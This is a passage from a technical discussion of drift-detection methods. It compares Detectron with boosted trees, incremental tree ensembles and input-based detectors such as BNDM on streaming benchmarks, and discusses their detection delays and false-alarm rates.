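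The Detectron's success with boosted trees on the heart disease data is consistent with this. Ginsberg and colleagues trained those trees on the old and new patients together, so every split could take the reversed labels into account. The incremental trees could not change their existing splits. The obstacle is incremental training, which an operator who can store the old data could avoid by fitting new trees for each test.

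The streaming study does not isolate rigidity as the cause, however. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independence, but the disagreement rates of the 4,950 pairs in a 100-tree ensemble are not independent, because each tree belongs to 99 pairs. The procedure has no calibration runs to correct for this. This dependence could explain some of the trees' false alarms, though the networks raised far fewer with the same procedure. Sá Neves and colleagues suggest making incremental trees more flexible by breaking them into separate rules and rebuilding them in a different order, but did not test whether this improves detection.

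Detectors that use only the inputs would have caught many of these changes sooner, but often with more false alarms. BNDM detected changes sooner than the trees on all three streams in the table, and it raised no false alarms on SEA0. On Hyp1, each of the five input-based detectors in the study raised at least 40 false alarms, and one raised 190. A short delay is weak evidence that such a detector responded to the change, because one of its frequent alarms is likely to come soon after any change by chance.
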